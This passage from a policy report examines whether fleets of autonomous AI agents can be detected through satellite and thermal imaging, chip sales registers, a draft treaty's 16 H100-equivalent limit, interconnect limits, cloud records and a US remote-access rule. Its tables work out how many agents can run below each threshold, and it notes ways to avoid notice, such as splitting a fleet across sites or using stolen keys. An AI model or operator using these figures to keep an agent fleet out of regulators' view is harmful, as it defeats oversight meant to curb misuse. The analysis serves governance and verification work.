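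Noise also comes mostly from cooling. Servers with eight GPUs have powerful fans that make them unpleasant to work beside, but walls muffle the sound. Large sites can still be heard from outside. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data center, a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower, where a constant low hum is a clue to what is inside. In Granbury, Texas, residents have complained for years about the fans of a 300 MW bitcoin mine.

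Neither case shows the smallest site that neighbors could hear, and a supermarket's refrigeration also hums all night. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sound and vibration useful for confirming a suspected site but not for finding one, because the sensors have to be close to it.

### What satellites can see

The best public evidence on satellite detection comes from work on very large data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. They then count and measure the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to work out the power of the computers inside. The analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

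Cottier and Bye applied this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026). The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they concluded that these buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for an estimated 286 MW of computing equipment.

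The satellite images also suggested which buildings were in use. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the fans indicated that the blades were turning, because satellites record each color at a slightly different moment and a moving blade appears in more than one place. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing equipment now in operation at 170 MW.

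The number of chips is much less certain. Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They inferred the chip type from Huawei's sales, because satellite images can't show what is inside the building. Ten thousand agents on three GB300 racks would use about 540 H100-equivalents, so the width of the confidence interval for this one site is nearly 200 times the size of such a fleet.

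Estimates can be wrong even at this scale. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. When its analysts mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model's estimate for one building was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

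Analysts also need to know where to look, so Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements or permits, then uses images to find the exact location and measure the site. In December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that data centers below 100 MW may together hold a significant amount of computing that it has missed.

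The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It finds images most useful for following construction and checking companies' statements. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. But the study warns that smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features, and that even very large ones may look too generic to find unless their location is already known.

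Only one test directly addresses how small a site a satellite search can find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to set a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centers.

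They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they say, even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

### Thermal images

Thermal cameras measure heat directly, which could help where a building looks ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature varies little throughout the day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. It considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and says they may also confuse data centers with industrial buildings. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared, since the heat from GPUs is hard to mask.

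The satellite company SatVu has published a thermal image of an American site in which active chillers and transformers stand out from dormant ones. According to DataCentreNews UK, the site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company and is one of the largest of its kind in the country. The image shows that satellites can be used to check whether a known, very large site is running. It also shows that AI hardware and mining hardware give off the same kind of heat.

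SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, each pixel covers about 12 square meters, which may be more than the whole outdoor cooler for one GB300 rack. Sunlight also makes the rack's heat harder to detect. At midday, it can deliver about 1 kW per square meter, or 4 MW on a supermarket roof of 4,000 square meters, which is more than 20 times the heat from the rack. The contrast is better at night, but a supermarket's refrigeration also gives off heat then.

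A drone or a camera across the street can detect much smaller sources, as the Birmingham and Oregon cases show, though something else had already led the police to both addresses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly recommends combining aerial and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that satellites and other methods that don't need a state's cooperation reveal the "broad shape" of its investments in computing and power. A single rack is far too small to change that shape.

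### Are thousands of agents conspicuous?

A fleet of several thousand agents running on H200s could plausibly need a conspicuous data center. At the 1.4 agents per GPU in NVIDIA's comparison, 4,100 agents would need 367 servers and about 4.9 MW. The operator would almost certainly have to arrange the supply with a utility, and the site would need a large bank of chillers. In the EU, the operator would also have to report the site's energy use. A satellite search might still miss the site, since Clymer's program missed one of 3.2 MW.

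The expectation is already weaker for a well-tuned fleet on old chips. At IBM and Red Hat's density of 4.6 agents per H100 with GLM-5.2, the same number of agents would need about 1.5 MW. This is still a substantial load, but hospitals and cold stores draw similar amounts of power.

The expectation is mostly wrong for a GB300 rack, which can run the same 4,100 agents on no more than 176 kW, plus perhaps 70 kW for their tools. An ordinary commercial building with a large enough electrical supply could house them. Its power use would look like a mid-size business customer's to the utility, and the cooler on its roof would be visible from the street.

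Taking 10 MW as the size at which satellites find sites reliably, one can work out how many agents a site could run before it reaches that size:

| Model and hardware | Agents at a 10 MW site |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 servers | about 8,400 |
| GLM-5.2, H100 servers | about 28,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 racks | about 235,000 |

These numbers leave out the power for tools. Including it would lower the last number by more than a quarter. The numbers also apply only to a fleet that has a site to itself. A fleet in a rented part of a large commercial data center has no separate outline, because an observer sees only the building.

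The next chips will further reduce the power that fleets need. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that they do more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation. With a tenfold gain, the GPU systems for 100,000 agents would need about 440 kW instead of 4.4 MW, though slow, unattended agents will probably gain less. The ordinary processors that run the agents' tools would still need about 1.6 MW, which would then be most of the fleet's power.

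A frozen-food warehouse, a bitcoin mine and a building that runs a fleet of agents look the same from outside if they draw the same steady electrical load. To tell them apart, an inspector has to enter the building or find a record of the chips.

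## Chip limits and cloud records as ways to notice a fleet

A data-center GPU usually passes through several companies before anyone runs a model on it. The chip maker sells it to a company that builds servers, a distributor may resell the server, and the buyer either uses the machine or rents it out. These transactions leave invoices and rental accounts. An investigator with access to these records could learn who has the hardware without recognizing the building that houses it.

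### Records of chips that people own

One detailed plan for using such records comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Governments would collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare them with what owners declare.

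Few companies make these products, so the records start in a small number of places. Smuggled chips are the main gap in those records. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. IBM and Red Hat measured 4.6 agents per H100 with GLM-5.2, and at that rate even 100,000 H100s could run 460,000 agents. A government with every official invoice could therefore still miss enough hardware for dozens of 10,000-agent fleets.

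The draft treaty would also create a register of chip clusters above a set size. Each government would report the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. For single chips and small groups, governments would have to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

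A register goes out of date if chips move without notice, so several proposals add location checks. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification describes two kinds. Inspectors could visit data centers to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, which they could do almost immediately with current technology. Several servers at known locations could also send signals to a chip and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server.

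Today's chips can't reliably prove their location in this way, because their makers did not design them to resist a well-resourced attacker. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Even a perfect location check would only confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. It would help find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal a fleet running on properly declared ones.

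### A limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The treaty draft would require any group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The same rule would apply to any group with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on the same job.

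Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s with training in mind. That many chips would take about a week to reach the amount of training the treaty would monitor, and two years to reach the amount it would ban. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters are harder to find, which restricts how low an enforceable limit can be. They consider clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They would still consider lowering the limit to eight.

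Two servers with eight H100s each come exactly to the limit in both computing power and memory, without crossing it. At 4.6 agents per GPU, they would run 74 agents on GLM-5.2. That estimate is optimistic, because IBM and Red Hat spread the model over far more GPUs. When Ayoub and colleagues divided the 8-bit version among 16 GPUs, each GPU held about 70 GB of weights, and an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. An operator with 16 H100s would need 4-bit weights or a smaller model.

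On newer chips, the memory limit matters more. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so an operator could have six if only computing power were limited. But Supermicro lists 288 GB of memory for the B300, and SemiAnalysis gives the same figure for each GPU in a GB300 rack. Five would exceed the 1,280 GB limit, so the operator could have only four.

Four GPUs would run fewer than 192 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is the total at an eight-GPU server's rate of 48 agents per GPU. Four GPUs have to hold the same 800 GB of weights as eight, so they have much less than half the space for contexts. The GB300 rack's rate of 57.5 agents per GPU would give 230, which is also too high, because NVIDIA attributes the rack's result to the fast connection among all 72 GPUs.

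SemiAnalysis' tests allow a better estimate. Eight B300s had room for 43 million tokens of context, and eight B200s, with a third less memory, had room for 22 million. Removing a third of the memory therefore cost 21 million tokens. Removing half would cost one and a half times as much, or 31.5 million:

43 million − 31.5 million = 11.5 million tokens

The 384 sessions on the B300 server had about 112,000 tokens of space each. At that rate, four B300s could hold about 100 agents.

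The next table gives the same kind of estimate for other hardware. The DGX Sparks reach the limit only if the memory shared by their processor and GPU counts as accelerator memory, which the draft doesn't specify.

| Hardware at or just under the limit | Model | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | GLM-5.2 | up to 74 |
| 8 H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 11 |
| 4 B300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 100 |
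| 8 H200s, basic settings | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 256 |
| 10 DGX Sparks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–20 |

According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, H200s are short of memory for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they give about as much performance for the money as newer chips when running only a few sessions.

An operator could therefore run about 100 agents on a strong model, or a few hundred on a weak one, without having to declare anything. Four B300s would cost roughly $200,000. But these GPUs normally come in servers of eight, which exceed the limit, so an owner who bought a standard server to run 100 agents would have to declare it.

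### Larger fleets under the draft treaty

Fleets of 1,000 or more agents exceed the limit with any of the server hardware considered here. The table converts the earlier GPU counts into H100-equivalents, counting an H200 as one because it has the same computing power as an H100.

| Agents | DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300 servers | GLM-5.2, H100 servers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 24 | 72 |
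| 1,000 | 60 | 224 | 720 |
| 10,000 | 540 | 2,176 | 7,144 |

Owners who exceed the limit must declare their chips, but officials still have to find those who don't. Scher and colleagues propose searching for the largest clusters first. Governments would locate those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Smaller clusters would take up to two years. On this schedule, officials would find a 10,000-agent fleet within ten days if it ran on H100s or H200s, and within 100 days if it ran on B300s. A fleet of 1,000 agents on B300s could go undiscovered for two years.

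The methods for finding chips also depend on how many there are. For a country searching its own territory, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful down to 1,000 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful at 100 and 16. They rate satellites as somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful below that. At 100 and 16, Scher and colleagues rely more on undercover purchases, monitoring of the black market and payments to owners who voluntarily hand over their chips. A 1,000-agent fleet on new chips falls in this lower range.

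The treaty would allow owners to keep running existing models in monitored facilities, as long as inspectors could confirm that they were not training new ones. A declared fleet of 10,000 agents could therefore pass inspection and keep running.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Why rules about training miss fleets

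The draft's main prohibition covers training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² would need inspectors' approval. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it does no training, so neither threshold applies. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that developers have already released. They would instead ban further training of those weights above 10²³ operations.

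That leaves room for smaller changes. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, an operator could train GLM-5.2 on about 42 billion more tokens before needing approval, and about 420 billion before reaching the ban. Adapting a model to one kind of work normally takes far fewer tokens.

Another way to prevent training is to limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. This works because copies of a model in training must constantly exchange updates to their parameters, whereas copies that are only answering requests have nothing to exchange. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group of chips would send and receive on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs serving users would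 need only about 1 megabyte per second, because it would send and receive just text.

They also tested the idea on two small servers with two A100s each. Training produced about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between the servers, 100,000 times the roughly 10 kilobytes per second produced by serving a model. A limit of 1 MB/s would have practically halted the training runs but still allowed text, image and video generation, although images came close to the limit at 700 kilobytes per second. A training method that exchanges updates only every 500 steps cut total traffic a hundredfold, but the bursts were still easy to tell from normal use.

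The test was small, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that newer training methods may need less communication. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings, a typical agent step adds about 1,100 tokens of text and takes 28 seconds. At two bytes per token, the 384 agents on a B300 server would exchange about 30 kilobytes per second with the outside, far below the limit. Some agent software resends the whole session at every step, which would raise the figure to about 3 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin foresee such cases and suggest letting operators negotiate a higher limit if they can show they need it.

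Link limits could still make some fleets less efficient. IBM and Red Hat's GLM-5.2 fleet relied on large data transfers between its H100 servers. At 1 MB/s, sending the saved cache of one 100,000-token context would take 75 minutes. If inspectors applied the limit between individual servers, such fleets would need a different design or a smaller model. A B300 server or GB300 rack that holds the whole model would lose no efficiency.

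These limits also cannot show what agents are doing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that the method cannot even distinguish one model from another when both are only serving requests. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

### What a cloud company knows about its customer

An operator who rents GPUs does not appear in any chip register, because the cloud company owns the chips. But the cloud company records the name and payment details the customer gave, the number and type of GPUs, and the hours of use. It can usually also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data they send. According to Scher and colleagues, cloud companies commonly do light monitoring of customers' workloads.

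A company that rents out whole machines does not normally see the model's instructions or output, so it knows much less about how the model is used than a company like Anthropic, which hosts a model and charges per token.

Cloud providers tend to look more closely at customers who spend more. At the rental rates used earlier, one B300 server for 100 agents costs about $31,000 a month, and three servers for 1,000 agents cost $93,000. Many small AI companies probably spend similar amounts. A fleet of 10,000 agents costs about $830,000 a month on 216 B300s, or up to $5.5 million on H100s. A provider is likely to negotiate a contract of that size in person and to know what the customer claims to be doing.

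Constant GPU use could be another sign, because an unattended fleet is much busier at night than most company services. But companies also rent GPUs to train models or process large collections of documents, and those jobs run overnight too.

Identity checks matter most for the small accounts that nobody looks at closely. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed a year later. The reporting duty covered training, so it would not have applied to someone who only ran an open-weight model.

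Verifying a customer's name also doesn't reveal who is using the account if its keys are stolen. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report used keys stolen from the company's customers, so the billing records pointed to the victims.

### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export law restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed this in 2014.

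The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license.

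The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule addresses running models as well as training them. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of resale. Chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction, so the government will have a record of many purchases in those countries.

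The threshold for "significant" computing power is high. The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and the threshold is 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s

For B300s, the same threshold is roughly 200 to 300 GPUs, depending on the number format used in the count. The next table shows how many agents a single customer could run at the threshold.

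| Hardware at the threshold | Model | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 1,100 |
| 758 H100s | GLM-5.2 | about 3,500 |
| 200–300 B300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 10,000–14,000 |

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough B300s for about 10,000 agents before the license requirement applied. It would reach the threshold with a much smaller fleet on older chips. The rule adds up computing power across data centers that share resources and work as one, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by using several linked buildings.

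The rule does not apply to customers from most other countries, whatever the size of their fleets. The hacker behind BOSSAI worked from Taiwan, so the rule would not have applied, and the operation was also far below the threshold. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 came from a listed country, but one B300 server could have run its estimated 56 to 140 agents, which is also far below the threshold.

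### What each measure would show

The next table compares the measures for fleets of three sizes, assuming that officials enforce each measure and that the operator keeps the fleet in one place or under one account.

| Measure | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | one server or a few, among many similar orders | a modest order on new chips, a large one on old chips | a large order that the seller would remember |
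| Draft treaty's limit | about at the limit on B300s | above it | far above it |
| Link limits | no effect | little effect, except on some fleets of older chips | little effect, except on some fleets of older chips |
| Cloud account | an ordinary customer | a mid-size customer on new chips | a major customer |
| US remote-access rule | below the threshold | below the threshold, narrowly on H200s | near the threshold on B300s, above it on older chips |

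Splitting a fleet among several sites or accounts weakens any limit that applies to each one separately. The draft treaty and the US rule both try to count connected hardware together. Sales records can still show one buyer's total purchases, wherever the machines end up.

### Does control of computing still limit misuse?

The Bureau of Industry and Security clearly thinks that access to chips matters even when a model already exists. Its rule lists cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among the activities that rented computing power could support. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. The argument applies even to published models, because someone still has to run them, and running more agents takes more chips.

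Critics answer that the danger posed by a given amount of computing power is not fixed. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that thresholds based on computing power predict risk poorly, because the relationship between computing power and capability is uncertain and keeps changing. Hooker was writing about training, where small new models often outperform large old ones. Her objection also applies to running models, since the same progress lets each chip run a more capable agent.

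Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so governments would have to lower a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and two after two years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, which they admit is controversial. If an existing model could already cause a catastrophe, they say, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would require more invasive measures.

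The number of agents per chip is also rising. At Li's estimated rate of 1.8-fold a year, four chips would run about 180 agents after one year and more than 300 after two, compared with 100 on four B300s. But part of that increase comes from new chips with more memory relative to their computing power, and the treaty's memory limit would slow that part.

Software can raise output without adding chips, so a chip count would not show the increase. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimization system, Maxwell, tripled the peak output of B200s running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with vLLM, and doubled each user's speed with more than a hundred sessions running.

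Another weakness is that a limit based on computing power alone, like the one in the US rule, is lenient toward older chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by operations per second, because all of these affect how well a chip runs models. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100 but about 60% of its memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast agents can write. The draft treaty is stricter toward A100s, since sixteen of them with 80 GB each would reach its memory limit, although they have the computing power of only about five H100s.

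Chips in private hands undermine the limits less than their number suggests, because a fleet of 1,000 agents would need 500 to 1,000 desktop machines. MIRI considers most consumer GPUs too weak to need monitoring for now, but notes that states would have to revise this as algorithms improve. The chips smuggled into China are a more serious gap because they are powerful enough for large models.

A chip limit could still slow an operator down. In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 software projects, an operator with 88 B300s could finish in a day. An operator who stayed under the draft treaty's limit, with about 100 agents, would need six weeks, and defenders could use that time to find and repair many of the same flaws.

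The limit would do much less against campaigns like those investigators have documented so far. BOSSAI's 12 agents, or all the dating-app personas, could probably have run on hardware below the limit. It would matter more if attackers could use large fleets without human reviewers.
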